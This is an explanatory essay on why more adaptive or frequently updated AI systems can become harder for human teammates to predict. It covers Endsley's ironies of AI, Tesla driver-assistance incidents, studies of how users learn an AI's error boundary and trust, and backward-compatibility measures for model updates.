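# Why better-adapting learning systems can become harder for human teammates to use

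## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on a task whose result depends on both, such as a driver and the software that helps steer the car, or a doctor and a program that estimates a patient's risk. Research on these teams grew out of older work on aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. Researchers in both the older and newer work have worried that getting better at its own part of the job can make a machine harder for people to work with.

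Driver-assistance software is a clear example. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta steers and changes lanes while the driver keeps watch. In 2023 Fred Lambert, editor-in-chief of the electric-car news site Electrek, was using a new release, version 11.4.7, as he drove towards Montreal at 118 km/h. The car pulled into the left lane to overtake and then veered at the median strip. Lambert steered back and almost lost control. A few moments later he let the software try again, and it did the same thing. This time he could see that it was heading for one of the gaps where emergency vehicles make U-turns. He wrote in *Tesla FSD Beta tried to kill me last night* that Tesla's early software used to take exit ramps it shouldn't, but that the company had fixed the problem and he had not seen it happen in years.

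A reader's comment under the article is more relevant. The reader wrote that his car did a good job on highways up to version 11.4.4. He said the older software didn't attempt lane changes it couldn't judge, while the newer software did and nearly cut off other cars. Neither man measured anything, and hand-written software also picks up bugs between versions. Still, the reader described software that could do more than before and that he now had to watch more closely.

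Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the "less able people are to understand" it. She was referring to learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

"Adaptive" can mean three different processes here. The first is task training, in which developers optimise a system until it does well at a task, before anyone uses it. This can produce behaviour that nobody can work out by inspecting the system's internals. The second is an update, in which developers retrain or replace a system that people already use, as Tesla did with 11.4.7. An update can make what users have learned about the system out of date. The third is adaptation to the user, in which a system adjusts during use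 to the particular person it is working with, the way a phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary. This can also make what users have learned out of date, but it happens gradually and has no release date to show when the system changed.

### The irony about understanding

Endsley's article lists five ironies. The first is that AI is still not that intelligent. The other four are that as AI becomes more intelligent and adaptive, people understand it less; as it becomes more capable, they become worse at compensating for its shortcomings; as it becomes more intelligent, they find it harder to tell its limits and biases and when to use it; and as it communicates more naturally, they find it harder to judge whether to trust it. Some of the supporting detail is out of date, because her remarks on what ChatGPT could and could not do describe the product as it was in early 2023. The irony about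 understanding doesn't depend on those remarks, only on the premise that AI systems sometimes fail and people have to notice when they do.

Endsley's argument relies on two concepts, mental models and situation awareness. A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does and when it succeeds or fails. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening at the moment, which involves noticing the information that matters, putting it together, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley thinks people build situation awareness with the help of their mental models, which they use to decide where to look and how to interpret what they see. For example, a driver who believes that the software mishandles gaps in the median will watch for gaps, keep her hands ready, and read a slight drift to the left as the start of a swerve, while a driver without that belief would see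 the same drift and think nothing of it.

Endsley gives two independent reasons why people would find it harder to form a mental model of a learning system than of older automation.

Learned behaviour has no visible rules. In a conventional controller, an engineer can find the line of code that closes a valve above a certain pressure, and a manual can give the operator that rule. A machine-learned system has no such rule to look up. Endsley notes that even the developers often don't know which features of a situation the system relies on, or where its limits lie. Users therefore have to generalise from watching the system succeed and fail, and they often do so wrongly. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people readily adopt very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and then resist correction. A system that rarely fails also gives users little experience of its failures,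 which is the experience they most need.

The other reason is that the system changes. Developers like machine learning partly because a system can keep improving as it handles new situations, but each improvement may make the user's mental model of it slightly more outdated. According to Endsley, users may not know that the system has changed, or they may know and still be unable to update their mental model correctly.

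An earlier Tesla case shows the first of these. In 2018 a driver who went by the name Beastpilot found that Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was steering his car towards a concrete lane divider. Weeks later an update seemed to fix the fault, but it came back in October and went away again. TechSpot's *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again* reports that it returned in 2019 with update 2019.5.15, after six months without trouble. Slashdot's *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider* quotes the driver's explanation of the danger: people assume that "if something's worked 100 times before, it's gonna work the 101st time." That is a good way to build a mental model of a machine that stays the same, but six months of uneventful trips past the divider gave him very little evidence of how the new software would behave.

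The case fits Endsley's description only loosely, because she describes systems that improve as they encounter new situations, whereas Tesla changed the cars through numbered releases. The difference mattered less to the driver than it might seem, because he could look up which version he had but could not tell from the number what the car would now do at that divider.

Either reason could hold without the other. Over years, a user can learn how an opaque system behaves if it never changes, and a user of a fully documented system can at least read what changed, even if it changes every week. A system that is both opaque and changing is harder to use than either, because the user has no rules to read and so cannot compare the old version with the new one. They have to relearn the system from experience, and by the time they have done so, the next version may be out. Endsley has kept to this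 view. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said that people are left guessing at why AI behaves as it does, and guess badly, "especially when systems change over time to become better and more highly trained."

### Older versions of the worry

Endsley took her title from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mostly about process plants, where a computer ran normal operation and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. The owners had installed the computer because it controlled the process better than the operator did, yet they asked the operator to check that it was working. Bainbridge thought this was impossible. When designers can specify decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator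 can't verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and has poor grounds for doing so if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job to begin with.

Bainbridge's advice on monitoring contains the trade-off that Endsley's claim depends on. Designers may have to give up some machine performance to keep the operator useful. If an operator must follow the details of the computer's decisions, Bainbridge wrote, then the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the operator can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically." Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its reasoning to find where they disagree.

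The computers in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* did not learn. They used rules that people had written, but they worked too fast and handled too many variables for operators to follow. So part of what people now blame on machine learning is much older than machine learning. The problem was still unsolved in 2017, according to a retrospective on the paper by Strauch, a retired accident investigator. By then, some 1,800 scholarly works had cited the original.

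Aviation researchers called the same difficulty "automation surprise", in which an automated system does something its crew did not expect, usually in conditions they seldom encounter. Flight management systems, the most advanced automation on the airliner flight deck, could leave experienced pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation and using it correctly.

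She had by then named a related idea, the automation conundrum. As *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes it, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. The conundrum is mainly about attention, though it is easily confused with the irony about understanding. Overseers of a machine that nearly always works stop looking closely, grow complacent and become less involved in the task, and poor displays make this worse. A pilot could know exactly how an autopilot works and still miss the moment it fails. The irony about understanding concerns a person who is watching the system closely and still cannot tell what it will do.

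*Ten challenges for making automation a "team player"*, a short 2004 essay by Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, is the closest precursor to the claim. It starts from the premise that people working together must be able to predict what their teammates will do in order to plan their own actions. Members of skilled human teams become predictable to one another through shared knowledge and through coordination habits of their own, which they develop over long experience together. Organisations with high staff turnover lack that experience, so they rely on explicit procedures instead.

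They argued that an AI partner must meet the same requirement, but that its strengths make this harder. People quickly hand tasks to a simple, deterministic mechanism whose workings they can see, but hesitate with a complex agent. Nineteen years before Endsley, they made a similar point: "Ironically, by making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable." Their example is a system that adapts to its user. The more it takes the initiative in adjusting to how its operator works, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the system's adjustments are confusing.

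Klein and colleagues wrote only that this "might" happen. They offered it as a risk for designers to consider and reported no experiment on it. Under their tenth challenge, on the cost of coordination, they also say that agents must conform to operators' needs instead of requiring operators to adapt to them. A designer who follows both passages has to build a system that fits its user and that the user can still predict, and they do not say how much of one to give up for the other.

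### A generalisation, not a measured law

Endsley did not measure the relationship implied by her wording, "the more, the less", in which one quantity falls as another rises. Her article is a review, in which she reasons from earlier findings to a general statement and then suggests remedies such as better displays and refresher training. To support the point that changing systems are hard to keep up with, she cites two of her own works, the 2017 article, which is also a review, and *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which the U.S. Air Force introduced as a vision document. One of her sources for the claim that users often lack training is *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), a record of her own six months with a Tesla Model S. She reported problems with driver training and with forming a mental model, but she was the only driver. These limits don't make her wrong, but they mean that the irony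 is a hypothesis from someone who knows the field very well, and that the tests have to come from other work.

The reasoning also has a gap. Endsley compares learned systems with hand-written ones and changing systems with fixed ones, but neither comparison implies that the better of two learned systems is harder to understand. It could be easier, because a driver whose software fails only in fog has one weakness to remember, while a driver whose software fails in fog, at dusk and near roadworks has three. Where the trouble comes from change, a system that got worse every month would be just as hard to keep track of as one that improved. The strong reading of the claim, that better adaptation itself makes a partner harder to understand, needs separate evidence.

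In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies of people working with AI agents. They criticized the field for often neglecting adaptability or ignoring how it affects a team's development over time.

Such evidence must also distinguish understanding a system from being able to use it. Endsley argues that people without an accurate mental model cannot predict the system, and so cannot choose good strategies for working around its deficiencies. Those strategies matter only to the extent that the system has deficiencies. Suppose an update lets a navigation program find much faster routes by weighing traffic data that no driver could follow. Drivers would understand its choices less well than before but arrive sooner, so team performance, the result that person and system achieve together, would improve. Conversely, an operator may understand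 a crude controller perfectly and still get poor results from it. People can also learn from long use to predict what a system will do without knowing why, and being able to predict it may be all they need.

Users' own reports of how well they understand a system are not enough to test Endsley's claim. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent and 21% that they relied on it too much. Her own meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. Researchers testing her claim need to have people predict what the system will do or catch its errors, and separately measure how well the team performs.

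## How do people learn when to rely on a system?

A person who works with an imperfect system has to decide, case by case, whether to rely on it. To decide well, she needs to know both how often the system is right and its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat the error boundary as a function that takes a case and the system's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" otherwise. The user's mental model, in its simplest form, is her guess at that function, based on what she can see of the case. She and the system may not see the same things. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the electronic record leaves out, while the system has the latest test results, which she hasn't seen. If two patients look alike to the doctor but differ in the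 system's data, the system's failures will look random to her even if they follow a regular pattern.

A worked example shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose that accepting a correct answer scores 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 4, and doing the work yourself scores nothing. A system gets 95 cases in 100 right. If its five errors all fall on one recognisable kind of case, a user who knows this does those cases herself, accepts the rest and scores 95 points. If the errors fall at random, her best option is to accept everything, which scores 95 − 20 = 75 points. A system with random errors would have to be right 99% of the time to match the first one. At 97% it would still be more accurate than the first system, but the team would score only 85 points.

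### Simple errors and regular errors

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. In the game, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, which the worker could accept, or the worker could press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, the same ratio as above. The experimenters decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects and could only score well by learning when Marvin failed.

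On average, workers did learn, and their earnings moved closer to a perfect player's over the rounds. But the process was uneven, as the record of one worker shows. Marvin failed on small circles for her. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue circles and lost money on them three times. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle, and only after that worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. The rule had two conditions, and the objects had only three visible features.

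She needed about five harmful failures to find that rule. With a system that fails once in a hundred cases, she would need about 500 cases to see that many, although the rarer failures would also do less harm.

The experimenters then varied the boundary. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, when Marvin failed on a single combination, workers scored higher if that combination had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors being more specific.

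The regularity of the errors also mattered. Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, depending on the condition, and never failed on anything else. Workers improved over time in all of these conditions, though they found the less regular errors harder to learn. In another condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the rule, where it was right 85% of the time, earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who overrode everything gave up very little.

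The 70% condition bears most directly on Endsley's claim. Given the same objects, a Marvin that fails on 70% of small circles is more accurate than one that fails on all of them, but its errors are harder to learn. The extra accuracy doesn't help the team, because a recommendation that is right 30% of the time is still not worth accepting at these payoffs. The user should override either version on every small circle. Improving a system in a weak area can therefore make its error boundary harder to see without helping the user, unless the system improves enough to be worth relying on there.

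This study was small, with 25 workers in each condition, and used a very simple task. The experimenters dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn. Marvin's errors came from a formula, so the results aren't evidence about whether training tends to produce irregular errors in real systems. Bansal and colleagues suggest that giving a model more features may raise its accuracy while making it harder for people to understand. This is hard to test in realistic tasks because people's own skill affects the team's score. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes measuring how well people can predict the errors instead, at least for judging whether teaching them about the system has worked.

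People might also struggle with errors that follow a simple rule but seem strange, such as failing at something easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, which could easily be chance.

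Anthis and colleagues explain this by saying that both patterns were about equally easy to notice, and point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation even though calculators are very unlike humans. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, because "it fails on simple diagrams" is as short a rule as "it fails on complex diagrams". People may still think less of a system that makes odd mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to mark every person near a railway track. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 more. Similarly, in Anthis and colleagues' data, failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did, but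 had no clear effect on what participants would pay.

### How many failures should change a user's mind?

A user also needs to know how likely the system is to be right on a given kind of case. The usual benchmark for learning this is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which treats each answer as a draw with a fixed but unknown chance of being correct. After c successes and f failures, the user's belief that the next answer will be correct should be

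belief = (S × p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

where p0 is her starting belief and S is the weight she gives it, measured in cases. An S of 10 means that she treats her starting belief as if it rested on ten cases she had already seen.

With the payoffs above, accepting an answer that has probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 80%. Suppose a user starts at 95% with S = 10 and the system begins to fail every time. After one failure her belief is 9.5/11, or 86%, and she should still accept. After two it is 9.5/12, or 79%, and she should stop. If she starts at 95% with S = 60, her belief is still just above 80% after eleven straight failures (57/71), so she should stop only after the twelfth (57/72).

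A system's accuracy rarely drops from 95% to zero. If it fell to 60%, the first user's belief would take about 8 cases on average to reach the threshold, and the second user's would take about 45. Users would lose an average of one point per acceptance during that time, so the second, more experienced user would lose about 45 points before she stopped relying on the system.

She would be following the formula exactly, but the formula treats the system's accuracy as constant, so her sixty old cases keep their full weight even if they came from a version that no longer exists. The number of consecutive failures she needs grows with S and p0, so users are slowest to notice a change in systems that have served them well for a long time. If she knows the system has been updated, she can give her old experience less weight.

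### What people do with feedback

Real users start with assumptions about how a system will behave. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what the model chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone with that expectation will be slow to learn which things a system does well and which it does badly.

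In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's learning with the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark. Each of their 240 participants did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

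To estimate S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer was correct and what they would believe if it was wrong. Under the formula, a participant's two estimates differ by 1/(S + 1), so someone who says 75% and 65% has an S of 9.

Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula required. A person who gives each new case half its proper weight behaves like someone whose S is twice as large. In the example above, that person would need four straight failures instead of two. Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Participants with more faith in the AI handed it more of the work.

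Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju later reanalysed the same 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. They measured updating with a slope, where 1 means that reports moved as far as the formula required and 0 means that they didn't respond. The slope was 0.494 across all reports but 0.949 among those that changed. The participants' apparent caution came partly from averaging many unchanged reports with a smaller number that moved nearly as far as the formula required.

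Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either ignore feedback or learn from it almost perfectly. Selecting only the reports that moved affects the slope, so a slope of 0.949 doesn't show that anyone was learning by the formula. People may also change their beliefs without changing their reports. A participant at 75% with S = 10 should move to 77% after a success, but she may leave her answer at 75 because she prefers round numbers or is tired of answering the same question.

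Still, rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their report after feedback in any of their 30 trials, even though their feedback was just as surprising as everyone else's. The two groups' beliefs were about equally far off at the start of a task, but by the end these participants were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else.

The AI's accuracy stayed fixed within each task, so neither the original study nor the reanalysis shows how people respond when a familiar system changes. Ten trials are also too few to build up much experience.

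### When reliability shifts without warning

Better evidence comes from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used these experiments to compare theories of learning. In them, 260 students classified ships with the help of automated advice, and after each ship they judged how likely the next piece of advice was to be correct. The experimenters changed the reliability of the advice without telling the students. In one experiment, the advice was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships, dropped to 30%, 50% or 70% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

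The students' judgements followed the changes but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The most recent outcomes had a large effect on them, which the Beta-Bernoulli formula cannot explain because it counts old and new cases equally. One alternative is the delta rule, in which a person moves her belief a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. If the fraction is a tenth, a user who starts at 95% falls to 85.5% after one failure and 77% after two. She stops relying on the system after two straight failures, however long she has used it. But two unlucky failures in a row will also put her off a system that is still 95% reliable.

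So the figure of twelve failures probably overstates how long an experienced user would take to react, since real people don't give all their old experience equal weight. But they may still react slowly. Strickland and colleagues consider another theory, that people leave a judgement alone until it looks clearly wrong and then change it a lot. That would fit the many unchanged reports that Biswas and colleagues found. But Strickland and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such jumps may appear only because, in some experiments, changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it.

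Hutchinson and colleagues changed how often the advice was right, which a person can notice by keeping a rough count. An update to a learning system can also change which cases it gets wrong. If an update fixes the errors on small circles but adds a slightly smaller number of new errors on red squares, the overall success rate rises, and a user who watches only that rate has no reason to become more careful. She will keep overriding the system's now-correct answers on small circles and accepting its new errors on red squares. Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of change in a companion experiment by updating the AI partway through the game.

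## Why can a more accurate update make the team worse?

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a doctor deciding which discharged patients to enrol in an expensive support programme that makes readmission less likely. An AI system predicts who will be readmitted and is right 95% of the time. After a year of using it, the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its advice about them and may decide wrongly for some.

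The doctor is hypothetical, so Bansal and colleagues tested whether an update could have this effect on real people. They went back to their assembly-line game and replaced Marvin, the AI assistant, with a more accurate version halfway through.

### Replacing Marvin

Workers again earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing "compute". The game had 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at the 75th. At 80%, a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

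A shorter paper on the same experiment, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the three kinds of update. In one group, Marvin made fewer errors overall but its error boundary stayed the same. Another group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The last group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. The compatible and incompatible updates both lengthened the boundary from two conditions to three.

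Marvin's accuracy rose by the same five points in every group. Workers who received a compatible update earned more than they would have with the old Marvin, but those who received an incompatible update earned less, because Marvin made errors in places where they had learned to trust it. Their earnings fell when the new version arrived and then steadied as they learned its boundary.

The damage could be large because of the payoffs. A worker who has learned the old boundary perfectly accepts 80 recommendations out of 100 objects and earns 320 cents. Suppose the update fixes all of Marvin's old errors but puts 15 new ones among the objects she accepts. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents. She would earn 340 cents if she learned the new boundary perfectly.

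So the update costs her 3 cents per object while she follows the old rule and gains her 0.2 cents per object once she learns the new one. It takes 15 objects to earn back what she loses on one. With 75 objects left, she would have to learn the new boundary within about four objects to break even, and she would usually see at most one error in that time. An update this incompatible had almost no chance of recovering her losses before the game ended. The actual workers hadn't learned the old boundary perfectly, so they stood to lose less from the update.

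The same update could be worth having over a longer period. A worker who needs 30 objects to relearn loses 90 cents and earns it back over the next 450 objects. In a job with thousands of cases, she would earn more overall, unless another incompatible update made her relearn before she had recovered the loss.

### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

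Engineers who work on image recognition often use a different measure of the same thing, the negative flip rate. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case a "negative flip" if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of all cases (*Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, 2024).

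Each measure can be worked out from the other. Suppose that out of N cases, both versions get r right, and f are negative flips. The old version then got r + f cases right, so

old accuracy = (r + f) / N

compatibility score = r / (r + f)

old accuracy × (1 − compatibility score) = (r + f) / N × f / (r + f) = f / N = negative flip rate

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. She accepts the AI's advice on 400 elderly patients and decides the other 600 cases correctly by herself. The old AI makes 50 errors, all among the 600, so none of them affects a decision. The new AI makes only 20 errors, but all are among the elderly patients, so she accepts every one. The update therefore reduces the AI's errors from 50 to 20 but increases the team's from 0 to 20.

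The old AI was right about 950 patients, and the new one is still right about 930 of them. The compatibility score is therefore 930/950, or about 98%, and the negative flip rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. This compatibility score is the lowest that any update from 95% to 98% accuracy could get, though a developer might find it reassuring. It is the lowest because the new version makes only 20 errors, and all of them are on patients the old version got right.

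Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that when the new version is nearly perfect, its compatibility score can be high even if most of its errors are new. They suggest also reporting the share of the new version's errors that the old version made. For the doctor's update that share is zero, and reporting it would at least prompt somebody to ask where the new errors are.

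Even together, the two scores don't measure whether anyone was relying on the AI in the cases that changed. Suppose a different update fixed all 50 old errors and made 40 new ones, all among the 600 patients the doctor decides by herself. Its compatibility score would be lower, at 910/950 or about 96%, but the team would still make no errors. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it introduces no new errors where a particular user trusts the AI, and globally compatible if it introduces none anywhere. They base their score on the global version because a developer with many users may not be able to track what each one has learned.

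As long as a user doesn't change which cases she hands to the AI, the effect of an update on the team is

change in team errors = negative flips among those cases − old errors fixed among those cases

This means users who understand the old version best have the least to gain from an update. The doctor had learned to hand over only cases where the AI made no errors, so the update could only add errors there. A colleague who had learned nothing and accepted all the AI's advice would go from 50 errors to 20. After the update, the two would make the same number of errors, so the doctor's year of learning would no longer help.

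If she knew the new error boundary, the update would help her. She could decide the 400 elderly patients' cases herself and accept the AI's advice on the other 600. If she judges elderly patients as well as she judges the others, the team would again make no errors, and she would have 200 fewer decisions to make.

An update's negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's error rate, so it is at most 2% for a version that is right 98% of the time and 0.1% for one that is right 99.9% of the time. If errors are about equally harmful, the most harm an update can do shrinks as the new version gets more accurate. This counts against the strong reading of Endsley's claim, that better adaptation itself makes a system harder to work with.

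### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to see how often ordinary training produces incompatible ones. They used three real prediction tasks: whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan, and whether a patient would die in hospital. For each task they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They tested both logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a multi-layer perceptron, a type of neural network.

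The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for someone who went on to have the outcome than for someone who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Task | Area under curve, first model | Area under curve, second model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
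| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital death | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Hospital death | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six updates improved the measure but introduced many new errors. In the worst case, logistic regression on hospital deaths, the second model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the first got right.

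Standard training does nothing to stop an updated model from making errors on cases the earlier model got right. The training penalty depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, so two equally accurate models count as equally good even if one keeps the old errors and the other makes entirely new ones. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors during retraining.

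The second model ranked patients better than the first, but with a score of 0.40, it may well have given fewer correct yes-or-no answers. If so, it was not a more accurate update in the sense that the new Marvin was. The score means that the second model failed on 60% of the cases the first got right, so its accuracy could be at most 1 − 0.6 × the first model's accuracy. If the first model was right 70% of the time, the second could be right at most 58% of the time. The second could match the first only if the first was right at most 62.5% of the time. Most patients in intensive care survive, so unless the researchers balanced the test cases, a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right more than 62.5% of the time.

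Compatibility and the area under the curve can give different results because compatibility depends on a threshold, the level of risk above which the model's answer counts as "yes", and the area under the curve does not. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, give an example in which both versions of the model rank every patient perfectly. The compatibility score is 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on where the developer puts the new threshold.

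A proposed alternative score uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other didn't. Of the pairs the old model ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new model also ranks correctly. With areas under the ROC curve of 0.68 for the old model and 0.77 for the new one, this score can't fall below (0.68 + 0.77 − 1)/0.68, or about 0.66. So a doctor who used the hospital-death model only to decide whom to see first would have faced far less disruption than a score of 0.40 suggests.

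Ötles and colleagues ran their own updates on the same kind of hospital data, training the first model on 500 patients and the second on 2,500. Ordinary retraining scored about 0.95 on their measure, even though they picked the best of 150 candidates partly for compatibility. This means the second model misordered about one in twenty of the patient pairs that the first had ordered correctly.

Bansal and colleagues' scores are probably worse than those of most real updates because their training data jumped from 200 examples to 5,000. Few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples, and few users would have come to rely on one. But a model's errors can change even when the developer adds no data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a credit-risk model twice on the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Over 25 trials, both versions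 were right about 70.5% of the time, and the average compatibility score was 94.5%. By the formula above, about 39 applicants in every 1,000 went from a right answer to a wrong one. (The paper's other score implies about 64, so its averages aren't quite consistent.) An update made for an unrelated reason could therefore change which cases the model gets wrong without improving anything.

Users can't always catch the new errors by checking how confident the system is. According to *ELODI* (2022), these errors, called negative flips, typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence as well as samples close to the decision boundary.

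The same thing can happen when people have turned what they know about a system into rules. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that uses a text-recognition model to read receipts. Staff have listed fake company names that fraudsters use, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. An update makes the model better at reading text overall, but it now reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the receipt goes through.

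### How much does the game tell us about real work?

The game's random labels let the study isolate the effect of mental models, but they also prevented workers from using their own knowledge to spot errors, as professionals can. A doctor may see that a system is wrong to predict that a frail patient with no one at home is unlikely to return, even if she doesn't know where the system usually fails. The workers could only accept a recommendation or give up the 4 cents. They were also recruited online to play a short game for small sums, so the experiment can't show whether someone who had used a system for years would relearn faster or more slowly.

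In another respect the game probably made relearning too easy, because workers got feedback on every object. The doctor's system predicts readmission within 30 days, so she has to wait a month to find out whether it was right. If she enrols a patient who then stays well, she can't tell whether the programme worked or the prediction was wrong.

Feedback also seems to strongly affect whether people become more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false positions in conversation. Participants trusted the models highly from the start, even if they had never used one, and relied on them less only after getting feedback on the models' failures. The study did not involve updates, but someone who starts with high trust in a system and rarely hears about its errors will be slow to notice new ones.

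Some evidence suggests that people notice when a system gets worse. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) showed participants a system whose accuracy rose, held steady or fell over several rounds, then compared their ratings of how it had changed. Those who saw it fall gave ratings about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw it hold steady, while those who saw it rise gave ratings about 1.4 standard deviations higher, so people picked up improvement more readily than decline. The doctor's task is harder, because her system had become better overall and worse only for some patients.

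People can accept an update that makes a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 participants correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round, the researchers offered a new version that matched those corrections more closely, having warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, this group rejected it only 42% of the time.

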